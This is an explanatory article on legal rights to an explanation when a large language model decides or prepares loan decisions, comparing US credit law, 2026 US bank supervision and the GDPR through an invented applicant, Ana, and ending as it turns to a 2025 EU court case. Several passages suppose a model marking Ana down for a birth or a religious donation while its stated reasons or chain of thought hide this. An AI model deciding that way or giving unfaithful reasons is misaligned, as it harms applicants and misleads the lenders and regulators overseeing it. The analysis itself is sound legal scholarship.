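# Legal rights to an explanation when a large language model makes the decision

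## What a right to an explanation is for, and what a language model changes

A right to an explanation entitles a person to learn why an organisation decided against them. These laws matter most when a computer program makes or prepares the decision. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant an adverse action notice, or offer one on request, stating the principal reasons for the refusal. European data protection and AI laws contain duties with a similar aim but different wording. Most of the practice of explaining decisions developed around scoring formulas with a short, fixed list of inputs. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can take in free text, and it is much less clear what counts as a reason when one of them decides.

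Ana, an invented applicant, asks a US lender for a personal loan of 15,000 dollars. The lender has her credit file, three months of bank statements and a letter in which she explains that she had no job for seven months after her son was born and went back to work five months ago.

Suppose first that the lender uses a scorecard, a table that awards up to 100 points based on four factors. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 60 and does not consider the letter.

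| Factor | Ana's record | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances as a share of credit limits | 82% | 10 | 30 |
| Missed payments in the past year | One | 18 | 30 |
| Time in current job | Five months | 6 | 20 |
| Monthly income | 3,400 dollars | 16 | 20 |
| Total | | 50 | 100 |

Ana scores 50 and the lender refuses her. Explaining the refusal takes only subtraction: she lost 20 points on card balances, 14 on time in her job, 12 on the missed payment and 4 on income. The lender can print the factors in that order, and anyone who has the table can check them. (Even here there is a choice to make. If the lender measures Ana's losses from an average applicant's points instead of from the maximum, the order may change.)

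Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a language model, gives it all three documents, and instructs it to approve or decline. If the model returns "decline", the lender has no table of points from which to work out the reasons by subtraction.

### Four purposes of an explanation

The explanation Ana needs depends on what she wants to do with it. She may want to understand the decision, to contest an error, to learn what to change before she applies again, or to find out whether the lender discriminated against her. Upstart's *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*, a US lending company's account of its own notices, mentions much the same aims: transparency, correcting inaccurate credit information, improving the chances of approval next time and preventing discrimination. Ana's case suggests that one good explanation does not serve all of these aims.

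Understanding is the easiest to satisfy. Ana can follow the explanation "Your card balances are high and you have been in your job for only a short time," and it accurately identifies what lowered her score the most.

But suppose the missed payment is not hers, and the credit bureau has confused her file with that of someone with the same name. Without that entry she would have 62 points and get the loan. A notice that lists the two largest factors is accurate but omits the one fact she could have disputed. To contest the error she needs to see the entry itself, preferably with a date and the creditor's name, and its rank among the factors matters little to her.

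Advice about the future requires different information. If the scorecard gives 20 points instead of 10 to anyone whose card balances are below half of their limits, Ana could reach 60 by lowering hers. From the reason "high balances", she would know to lower them, but not by how much. A counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision, would give her both, because it would include the 50% threshold for approval. But she could spend a year paying down her balances and never discover that somebody else's missed payment was in her file.

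Detecting discrimination is the hardest of the four purposes. US law forbids a lender to decide on a prohibited basis, such as race or sex. "Short time in current job" is true of Ana, and equally true of a man who changed employers last spring. With the scorecard, an examiner can at least confirm that both of them get 6 points (checking whether the factor weighs more heavily on women as a group requires data on many applicants). The language model, however, had the letter. If it marked Ana down because she had a baby, "short time in current job" would still describe her file correctly while hiding what happened. Finding that out requires comparing cases, for example by giving the model the same file with a different reason for the gap. Ana cannot do this from a notice, so this purpose falls largely to regulators, courts and the lender's own testers.

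It makes little sense, then, to ask whether a method of explanation is adequate without asking for which purpose.

### What happens inside a language model's decision

An input is any item about a case that the lender gives a model, such as Ana's income, the missed payment or a sentence in her letter. The output is what the model returns, such as a number of points, an estimated probability of default or the word "decline". Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it changed the output in one case. The subtraction on Ana's scorecard is about the simplest form of attribution.

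A language model estimates which words are likely to follow the words so far. In the glossary to its *Risk Assessment Questionnaire (RAQ)* (2026), the European Banking Authority defines a large language model as one that uses a type of neural network called a transformer, has billions of parameters and learns from massive collections of text. It answers questions, translates or summarises by predicting the most relevant words. The parameters, also called weights, are numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the model processes Ana's file. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three months of bank statements might come to several thousand tokens. The prompt is all the text the lender supplies, including both instructions and documents.

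Self-attention, the central operation of a transformer, shows why the model yields no points table. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model multiplies its representation of each token by three learned matrices of weights to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with the keys of the other tokens, converts the results into scores that add up to one, and uses those scores to take a weighted sum of the values. The output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. Large models repeat this through many layers, so the final representation of "seven months" depends on the text around it: the birth, the new job, perhaps the card balances. The phrase therefore has no fixed number attached to it in the language model, whereas the scorecard gives 6 points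 for five months in a job whatever else is true of the applicant.

Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. In Ana's case it might look much like a credit officer's memo, with remarks on the balances and the employment gap, and the lender might be tempted to copy it into the notice. Atakishiyev and colleagues caution that it remains unclear whether such reasoning is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the output. They also distinguish "local" explanation, which accounts for one particular output, from mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Ana is asking for a local explanation. She does not need to know how the model works in general, although someone may have to know a good deal about that to answer her reliably.

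The scorecard's designer picked four factors before Ana applied, but nobody chose the factors for the language model. It has every line of her bank statements, including, say, a donation to a mosque or a payment to a fertility clinic, and any of it could affect the output. The lender can also ask the model for reasons whenever it needs them and get fluent ones in seconds, but it has no way to tell whether they are correct.

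The lender may also know very little about the model. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (2026), Machado, a member of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board, pointed out that banks often get generative AI, which includes language models, from a few large providers, and that the underlying models are not fully transparent to their users. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey of regulated firms' use of AI, conducted by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Financial Times, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of these third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. About 100 firms completed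 the survey, and the figures cover AI of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to lending. Still, they suggest that many firms could not explain a supplier's model to Ana even if they wanted to.

None of this excuses the lender. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) quotes Peter Idziak, a US lawyer who advises mortgage companies, on the legal position: "You can't just say 'The AI said so.'"

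### Do language models decide on loans today?

There is little evidence that they do so on their own, and the best of it comes from supervisors. Between May and August 2025, the European Central Bank held workshops with 13 banks from nine countries, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), none of them used generative AI for that purpose, citing development time, cost and doubts about trustworthiness. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, add that the banks mainly used models built from decision trees, and warn against generalising from such a small sample.

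The banks reported all this about themselves, and the finding is now more than a year old, which is a long time in this field. But the supervisors picked banks that already used AI for credit scoring or fraud detection, so one would expect to find language models there if they were common in credit scoring. Some of these banks fully automated decisions on small retail loans, which is roughly Ana's situation, but they used the older kind of model.

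According to newer figures from the British survey, as 凤凰网 relays it, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps and are usually built on a language model. Only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. British supervisors still treat credit assessment as a new area. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) lists it among the "edge cases" that a forum of regulators and firms planned to examine, along with the difficulty of explaining generative AI.

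Some reports from the United States seem to go further, but they don't establish that a language model makes the lending decision. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks there let AI tools score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, but "AI" covers decision trees as well as language models. A closer case is Affirm, which offers instalment loans at shop checkouts. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) describes a transformer-based model that decides in real time and approves some people whom Affirm's earlier models declined, including people with no FICO score, the standard US credit score. Transformers can process sequences of account records as well as words, so the architecture alone does not make this a language model. Some of the difficulties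 in explaining a language model would probably still apply.

US regulators are still gathering facts about how banks use AI. Sexton, citing Reuters, wrote in June 2026 that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had begun asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas. The OCC's framework followed in November 2026.

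These sources concern finance, so their low figures for banks are no guide to how often employers let a language model reject job applicants or benefits agencies let one refuse claims.

### Models that prepare the file

There is much better evidence that lenders use generative AI and agents to prepare files for someone else's decision. *IACPM McKinsey Gen AI Webinar 2025* (2025) describes a survey of lenders by the IACPM, an association of credit portfolio managers, and the consultancy McKinsey, in which the priorities included supporting underwriters by synthesising material and drafting memos. Very few uses had reached full deployment at first, according to McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business*, an undated article on survey results.

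By 2026, banks were using AI agents in loan processing. TD's agent gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications, according to Crosman's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (2026). At First Internet Bank of Indiana, compliance reviews of government-backed small-business loans used to take eight to ten hours, and agents cut that time by 87%, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). Machado lists document analysis among the three main uses of generative AI at European banks, alongside IT operations and customer-facing work.

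Even when a person or a scorecard makes the decision, an explanation of it can miss what a language model left out or got wrong beforehand. Suppose a model condenses Ana's letter to "seven-month employment gap, personal reasons", and a loan officer reads the summary and declines. The officer can honestly give unstable employment as the reason, but that explanation won't reveal that the gap followed a birth and that Ana is back at work, because the officer never learned either fact. Or suppose the model fills in the scorecard and misreads the letter, so that "time in current job" becomes zero. The lender can then explain exactly how the score was calculated, but the score will rest on a false fact. In both cases, Ana needs to see what the model passed on as well as the reasons for the decision.

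A person's involvement also does not prove that the person weighed anything. The ECB noted that banks interpret "human in the loop" differently, and that for some it meant only that an employee explains the decision to customers on request.

### Models that only draft the notice

At Upstart, a language model plays a still smaller part, after the decision. A separate AI model decides on the loan. Shapley values, an attribution method, then measure how much each input contributed. The company adds up the results for groups of similar inputs, such as several measures of recent credit inquiries, and ranks the groups by how much they hurt the applicant. The language model drafts a message for each group, which a person reviews and refines before Upstart uses it. The company said it would introduce this drafting step by the end of 2024.

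The language model therefore chooses neither the outcome nor the reasons, and nobody has to look inside it to explain a refusal. The wording can still mislead. "Balances too high" would be wrong for an unusual applicant whose low balances counted against them, so Upstart checks each message against the applicant's own figures. It also distinguishes unfavorable data from missing data. An applicant who left out their savings should be told that the information was missing, because "current savings and investments" would suggest that Upstart had seen the figure and found it too small. Under such a system, Ana would receive a sentence about her card balances that a person had approved before she applied, and its accuracy would depend on the attribution behind it.

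## What US credit law requires a lender to tell a rejected applicant

Rejected applicants in the United States have had a right to reasons for fifty years. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex and marital status. In 1976 it extended the act to race, religion and other grounds, and required lenders to explain refusals. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that now writes the rules under the act, cites a federal appeals court that called the notice provisions "perhaps the most significant" of the 1976 amendments.

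Congress and the courts expected the notice to discourage discrimination, because lenders would know that they had to explain their decisions. They also expected it to help applicants improve their credit or, if the lender had acted on wrong information, get the mistake corrected. Congress hoped for more competition among lenders as well. Apart from competition, these are roughly the purposes distinguished in Ana's case. But the notice's expected effect on discrimination depends on the lender knowing why it rejected an applicant, which nobody had much reason to doubt in 1976.

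The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give specific reasons in writing and leaves most of the detail to Regulation B. In July 2011, the Dodd-Frank Act transferred responsibility for that regulation from the Federal Reserve to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which republished the rules as *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). Under section 1002.9, a lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender can either include its reasons in that notice or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit.

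### What counts as a reason

Under section 1002.9(b)(2), the statement of reasons must be specific and indicate the principal reasons. The lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or policies, or say only that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score. "Our AI system did not approve your application" would presumably also be insufficient.

The requirement that matters most for AI comes from the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, under which the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A factor here is an input or a group of related inputs. Ana has been in her job for only five months, which is a plausible reason to reject her, but the lender may not give it unless it played a part in the decision.

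The regulation does not set the number of reasons a lender must give. According to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, but this is only advice about readability. For credit scoring systems, the lender must not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. This requirement rarely conflicts with the advice when a scorecard has four factors, but when a language model has read several thousand tokens, six factors might have influenced its decision about equally. On a plain reading, the lender must then list all six, although it could also argue that none of them was "principal".

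The commentary does not, however, require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so a lender may write "length of residence" instead of the clearer "too short a period of residence". Ana's notice could list only "card balances; time in current job", leaving her to guess whether each was too high or too low. The lender would not have to tell her how low her balances needed to be for her to get the loan. US law therefore does not require a counterfactual explanation, even though Congress wanted notices to teach applicants something.

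The commentary is stricter about embarrassing or puzzling reasons. For example, a lender that relied on "age of automobile" has to disclose it even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness. Suppose the language model marked Ana down mainly because her bank statements showed a donation to a mosque. The lender could not give "insufficient savings" as the reason instead just because it looks better. It would have to put the donation in the notice, which would give Ana evidence of religious discrimination.

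The CFPB describes two methods a lender can use to find the principal reasons behind an applicant's score, but requires neither. One picks the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. The other uses the average for all applicants. The lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one. The methods can rank the factors differently, so even for a simple scorecard, the law accepts more than one explanation for the same refusal.

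If a single negative fact, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic denial, the lender must disclose that fact and does not need to rank reasons. This would cover a rule in a language model's prompt. If the prompt includes "decline anyone with less than six months in their current job", and the model applies that rule to Ana, the lender knows the reason because it wrote the rule. It still has to check that the model followed the instruction.

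### Key factors behind a credit score

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also applies when a lender relies on outside information, such as Ana's credit file. The lender must disclose this, and if a consumer report contributed to the refusal, it must name the company that supplied the report, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out. Ana can then get a free copy of the report and dispute what is in it. The report is her best chance of finding the missed payment that belongs to somebody else.

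If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. According to the commentary, disclosing these factors does not satisfy ECOA's requirement to give the principal reasons for the rejection, even though the two lists look similar.

Suppose Ana's credit score is 640, and its key factors are high balances and a late payment. The language model receives the score along with the rest of her application. Perhaps the score was acceptable, and the model declined her because of the employment gap in her letter. The key factors would then correctly explain her score but not the decision. Whoever computed the score can readily supply its key factors because they used a fixed formula, but the lender has to work out the principal reasons for the decision itself.

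The FCRA also gives applicants little protection when a lender relies on the kinds of documents that language models read best. PYMNTS notes that a borrower refused over rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record. Ana supplied her letter herself, so no reporting company has a duty to investigate if she disputes how it was read. If the model misread "seven months" as "seventeen months", the lender does not have to tell her so in either notice.

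### Is a language model a scoring system or a judge?

Regulation B divides methods of evaluating applicants into two categories, each with its own rules about the reasons a lender must give for a rejection. Its drafters had scorecards and loan officers in mind, and it is unclear which category a language model belongs in.

Section 1002.2 defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness mechanically, from key attributes of the applicant and the transaction. To qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", it must meet four further conditions. The developer must base it on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, design it to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, and use accepted statistical methods to develop and validate it. The lender must also revalidate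 it periodically and adjust it if necessary. Any system that does not qualify is "judgmental", even if no person exercises judgment.

The lender might give a general-purpose language model Ana's file and tell it to approve or decline her application. The developer trained the model on text of all kinds rather than a sample of the lender's good and bad borrowers. The model therefore doesn't meet the conditions and counts as a judgmental system, however mechanically it operates.

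The answer could change if the lender trained the model further on its own past loans, had it output a probability of default, set a cut-off and tested the results against later repayments. The model would then be closer to a statistically sound scoring system. A lawyer could still object that a page of free text is not a set of "key attributes", and the regulation does not resolve this question.

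Each classification raises problems. In a judgmental system, the commentary requires the reasons to relate to factors in the applicant's record "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". If a loan officer reads the model's memo and decides, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the model decides alone, no person fits the description. It seems more natural to treat the model as that person than to conclude that the lender has no valid reasons to give and so may not decide this way, since the sentence was presumably not written with machines in mind. But the requirement then excludes almost nothing, because the model processes every line of the file. Counting only the criteria in the lender's prompt as factors would be wrong whenever the model reacted to something else, because the general requirement of accuracy covers factors "considered" as well as factors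 "scored".

The judgmental category appeals to lenders because the commentary gives no method for choosing reasons in such a system. A lender could offer the model's written reasoning as its explanation, just as loan officers state their reasons without anyone computing attributions. That reasoning would have to be accurate, as a loan officer's must be. There is some support for treating the two alike, since people are also sometimes wrong about their own motives and the law has tolerated that. But a court can question a loan officer about the stated reasons, while checking a model's account is something research can do.

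A language model treated as a scoring system faces the stricter rules on selecting reasons. The reasons may relate only to factors actually scored, and the method of choosing them must produce results substantially similar to those of one of the two comparisons with averages. A scorecard lists the points needed for these comparisons. With a language model, the lender would first have to decide what the factors are (is "seven months without a job" separate from "after my son was born"?) and then estimate a number for each. It could use feature attribution to make the estimates, but it would have no table of points to check whether the results were similar enough to those of either comparison.

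Many lenders would probably combine a model with another method, and the commentary is more helpful for those cases. The reasons must come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. Suppose Ana has corrected her credit file and scores 62 on the scorecard, but a language model then reads her letter and rejects her. The notice must give reasons based on the factors the model used, even if the scorecard used them too. If her score falls in a gray band that triggers a further review, and she fails that review, the reasons must come from both parts. If the model only fills in the scorecard, the decision depends on the score, and the notice lists scored factors.

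The classification also affects how a lender may use age. Regulation B lets a qualifying scoring system use age as a predictor, within limits that protect older applicants, while a judgmental system may consider age only as it bears on a relevant element of creditworthiness. A lender whose language model counts as judgmental would be wise to remove dates of birth from the file, or at least test whether they affect the outcome.

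US credit law presupposes that a decision has factors someone can name, and that a few of them were the main ones. A lender could identify the main factors by feature attribution, by experiment, or by designing the decision so that the factors are known in advance. The comments on scoring come close to presupposing feature attribution, because both methods they describe give each factor a number and rank the numbers. But those methods are optional, and the law has always accepted reasons without numbers for judgmental systems.

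### The two withdrawn circulars

The CFPB addressed AI in two circulars, which are policy statements advising the authorities that enforce federal consumer finance law. Circular 2022-03 dealt with lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to accurately identify the reasons for a refusal. The CFPB concluded that these lenders have the same duty as any other, and that a lender may not use an algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender cannot defend itself by saying that it does not understand its own method.

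The 2022 circular took a firmer line than the bureau had before. Goodwin, a law firm, contrasts it with a 2020 blog post that described the existing rules as having "built-in flexibility" compatible with AI. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a regulation can allow different methods and still require accuracy. But a lender encouraged by the post when choosing a model in 2020 would have read the circular as a warning.

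An endnote in the circular also covers methods that lenders use to explain a decision after it is made. The CFPB wrote that these methods only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. Feature attribution, as lenders usually apply it to complex models, is one of these methods. The CFPB did not ban it in the endnote, but left the lender to prove that the approximation is accurate.

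In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB concluded that lenders using AI may not rely on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms if those reasons do not match the real ones. BH Law PLLC cites an example from the circular in which the AI refuses an applicant because of their profession, and "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. Ana's lender could easily make this mistake by ticking the stock reason "length of employment" when the model had counted the gap before she took the job against her.

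The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, but the withdrawal did not change the law they interpreted. Congress put the duty to give specific reasons in the act, which the bureau cannot repeal. The official commentary, which the CFPB did not withdraw, requires the reasons to be accurate and bars lenders from omitting a principal reason. The commentary on the sample forms also supports the main point of the 2023 circular, that a lender does not comply by ticking the closest reason listed if it was not the factor actually used.

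No official text now explicitly applies these rules to opaque algorithms, and the endnote on validating approximations is gone, so a lender could claim that "accurately" means as accurately as current methods allow. That argument is weak because the commentary contains no exception for difficult technology. Still, Regulation B has never specified how large an error in an attribution would make a reason inaccurate, and the CFPB has left that to courts and examiners.

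### What bank supervisors added in 2026

For fifteen years, bank supervisors checked banks' models against guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses from a model that is wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under the new guidance, validation is supposed to show whether a model is reliable and where its limits are. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models. Such work could establish whether a lender's stated reasons are accurate.

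A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore applies if a bank refuses Ana with a model built from decision trees, but not if it uses a language model, which is much harder to explain. For the language model, the bank relies on its own risk management and governance practices. The exclusion has limited practical effect because the guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and contains no enforceable standards. Another footnote preserves the agencies' power to act on violations of law, which would include giving inaccurate reasons under ECOA.

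The agencies announced that they would request information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), a blog post on the site of FINOS, an open-source foundation for finance, describes the exclusion of generative AI as a chance for the industry to help shape what comes next rather than a retreat.

The OCC then moved on its own. On 4 November 2026 it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title does not refer to machines that outperform people. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" for the technologies that it previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and growing capabilities. The framework covers credit decisions, and the OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already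 deals with the others. (The OCC prepared the text with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.)

The OCC's supervisory framework covers explanations briefly and in general terms. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, the compliance section starts from the position that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. The OCC then acknowledges that a system's complexity and opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a violation. When a bank classifies the risk of a use, it may consider explainability, along with the effect on customers and whether the decision can be reversed. The OCC also reminds banks that notifications required by law could apply. Examiners can therefore raise the topic of explanation, but they have no standard here for judging whether an explanation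 is good.

A more useful principle for Ana's case is that risk may depend on the consequences of a failure and on how much authority the bank hands over, rather than on technical sophistication. The OCC gives the example of a simple program that can initiate payments, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. By the same logic, a language model that refuses loans deserves closer scrutiny than the same model drafting memos for a loan officer. However, the framework creates no requirements for banks.

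Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, criticized the framework later in November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's complaint that the OCC does not address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and leaves banks to work out how AI affects fair lending. Evan LeFlore, who directs the group's work on AI, questioned how a bank could call its processes credible if it can't explain a denial. His colleague Phillip Basil objected that the framework omits the ultimate responsibility of boards and senior managers, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

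Basil has a point about the inconsistency. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category and does not require a separate risk appetite for it, yet according to Morrison Foerster's summary, the governance section calls for boards and senior managers to set one. The complaint about explanations is partly unfair, because an examiner's handbook cannot weaken a duty that Congress imposed, and ECOA already entitles applicants to reasons whatever technology the bank used. So the group's demand in an earlier report for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI would add little in consumer lending. Its demand for independent audits of lending models would add much more, because someone has to check whether the reasons are true, and the framework does not require banks to let outsiders do so.

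### Enforcement, and the notice as a check on discrimination

Cases about inaccurate reasons from AI are still rare. The clearest so far is a settlement of 2.5 million dollars that the attorney general of Massachusetts reached in July 2025 with Earnest, a student lender. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its underwriting models for discriminatory effects, and also that its notices failed to give rejected applicants accurate reasons. One of the inputs was the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college, which allegedly put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Because Earnest settled, no court ruled on the allegations, and the dispute concerned scoring models rather than a language model. But it does show that a state was ready to pursue inaccurate notices two months after the CFPB had withdrawn its circulars. (Some states are also adding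 explanation duties of their own, Colorado among them.)

Applicants can also sue under ECOA, but they have no reason to suspect an inaccurate explanation if it matches their file, as "time in current job" would match Ana's. This probably explains part of the shortage of cases. It also means that enforcing the duty of accuracy depends heavily on examiners and state investigators who can see the lender's records.

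The same weakness limits the notice as a check on discrimination. If Earnest's applicants had read "default rate at your college", they could at least have asked why that should count against them. But a single letter would not have shown them how the factor affected one group compared with another. PYMNTS reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending. An accurate notice would at least name such a record.

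Applicants have traditionally been able to challenge such patterns through disparate impact claims, which target a practice's unequal effects and don't require proof of intent. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to end these claims under Regulation B. It changed the regulation in 2026, and opponents sued in October over the changes. If applicants have to prove intentional discrimination, the statement of reasons becomes more important as evidence, because it is often the only account of the decision they receive.

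A lender's stated reasons are also weaker evidence of why an applicant was rejected when a language model makes the decision. Congress required lenders to give reasons in 1976 on the theory that having to write them down would make lenders avoid bad ones. That works on a loan officer, who knows while deciding that an explanation will follow. It doesn't work on a model that marks an applicant down for having had a baby, and the lender may never find out what the model did. The duty to explain can then deter discrimination only earlier, when the lender chooses the model, decides which documents to give it and tests how it treats similar applicants.

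## What the GDPR and EU consumer credit law require

Suppose Ana lives in Germany and a bank there turns her down for a similar loan. Her right to an explanation comes mainly from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, so the same provisions protect job applicants and mobile phone customers. These provisions can entitle Ana to more than a US notice would give her. But the most important provisions apply only to automated decisions, and for years lawyers disagreed about whether they gave anyone a right to an explanation.

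### The words of the GDPR

In the GDPR, a "controller" is the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. Here it is the bank. Articles 13 and 14 list what a controller must tell people when it obtains their data, and Article 15 lets people ask for information later. All three require a controller that makes automated decisions of the kind described in Article 22 to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to tell people why the processing matters for them and what its "envisaged consequences" are.

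Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. A bank that relies on contract or consent must still let Ana obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

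None of these articles mentions an explanation of the decision. The word appears only in Recital 71, a part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duties by itself. According to the recital, the safeguards should include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The recital also gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of the decisions it covers.

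Article 22(4) bars a controller from basing an automated decision on special categories of data, such as religion or health, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. A bank could easily break this rule by using a language model. If the model processes Ana's full bank statements, its inputs include her donation to a mosque, which a scorecard would leave out, and the bank would find it hard to prove that the donation did not affect the decision.

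### The debate over whether the right exists

In 2017, before the GDPR applied, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that it contained no right to an explanation of individual decisions. The European Parliament's version had listed an explanation among the binding safeguards, but the final text mentioned it only in the recital, which suggested to them that the legislators had left it out of the binding text on purpose. They also argued that "the logic involved" can only mean how the system works in general, because controllers must provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 when they obtain the data, before there is any decision to explain. They read Article 15 the same way because it uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which lie in the future. On this reading, the bank could satisfy the GDPR with a general description of its model, without explaining its decision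 about Ana.

Selbst and Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that explaining a system can be separated from explaining its decisions, because anyone who understands a fixed formula and knows the inputs can work out the result. Malgieri and Comandé read the GDPR articles in combination and found a right to "legibility", meaning that people must be able to understand how an algorithm used their data, not just receive some information about it.

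The drafting history was probably the best argument against the right. The argument about timing is weaker, since Ana can make her Article 15 request after the refusal. And she can hardly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same premise and points out that France and Hungary wrote an explicit right to an explanation into national law. That could mean that the two countries thought the GDPR required one, or that they thought it didn't.

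Selbst and Powles's argument about formulas works for Ana's scorecard but does not apply well to a language model. Someone with the model's weights and the full prompt can reproduce the output, or at least the probability of each possible output, and still not know why the answer was "decline".

### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets EU law for national courts. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU had to determine who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

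A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and a broad outline of its methods. It refused to disclose which elements it had used or how it had weighted them, which it regarded as trade secrets, and added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint. She challenged the rejection in a Wiesbaden court, which asked the CJEU whether the score itself was an automated decision.

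Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. The second condition was met because SCHUFA computed its scores automatically. For the third, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself a decision.

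The CJEU wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it generally lacked the information. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception covers it, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German law on scoring qualified as one.

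Under the judgment, a decision on Ana's loan can fall within Article 22 even if a loan officer signs it. If the bank's language model recommends "decline" and officers follow its recommendations almost every time, the recommendation counts as the decision. The law is less clear if the model only condenses her letter to "seven-month employment gap, personal reasons". A summary contains no recommendation, but an officer may rely on it just as heavily. Ana could argue that the CJEU refused to treat a score as merely preparatory, but a court might answer that an officer who weighs the summary against the rest of the file has made their own decision.

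The CJEU could close the gap because SCHUFA knew how it calculated its scores. But if a bank buys a language model, the supplier may not be able to explain the output either.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: the procedure and principles actually applied

SCHUFA did not settle how much a person is entitled to know once Article 22 applies. The CJEU addressed that question on 27 February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, better known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

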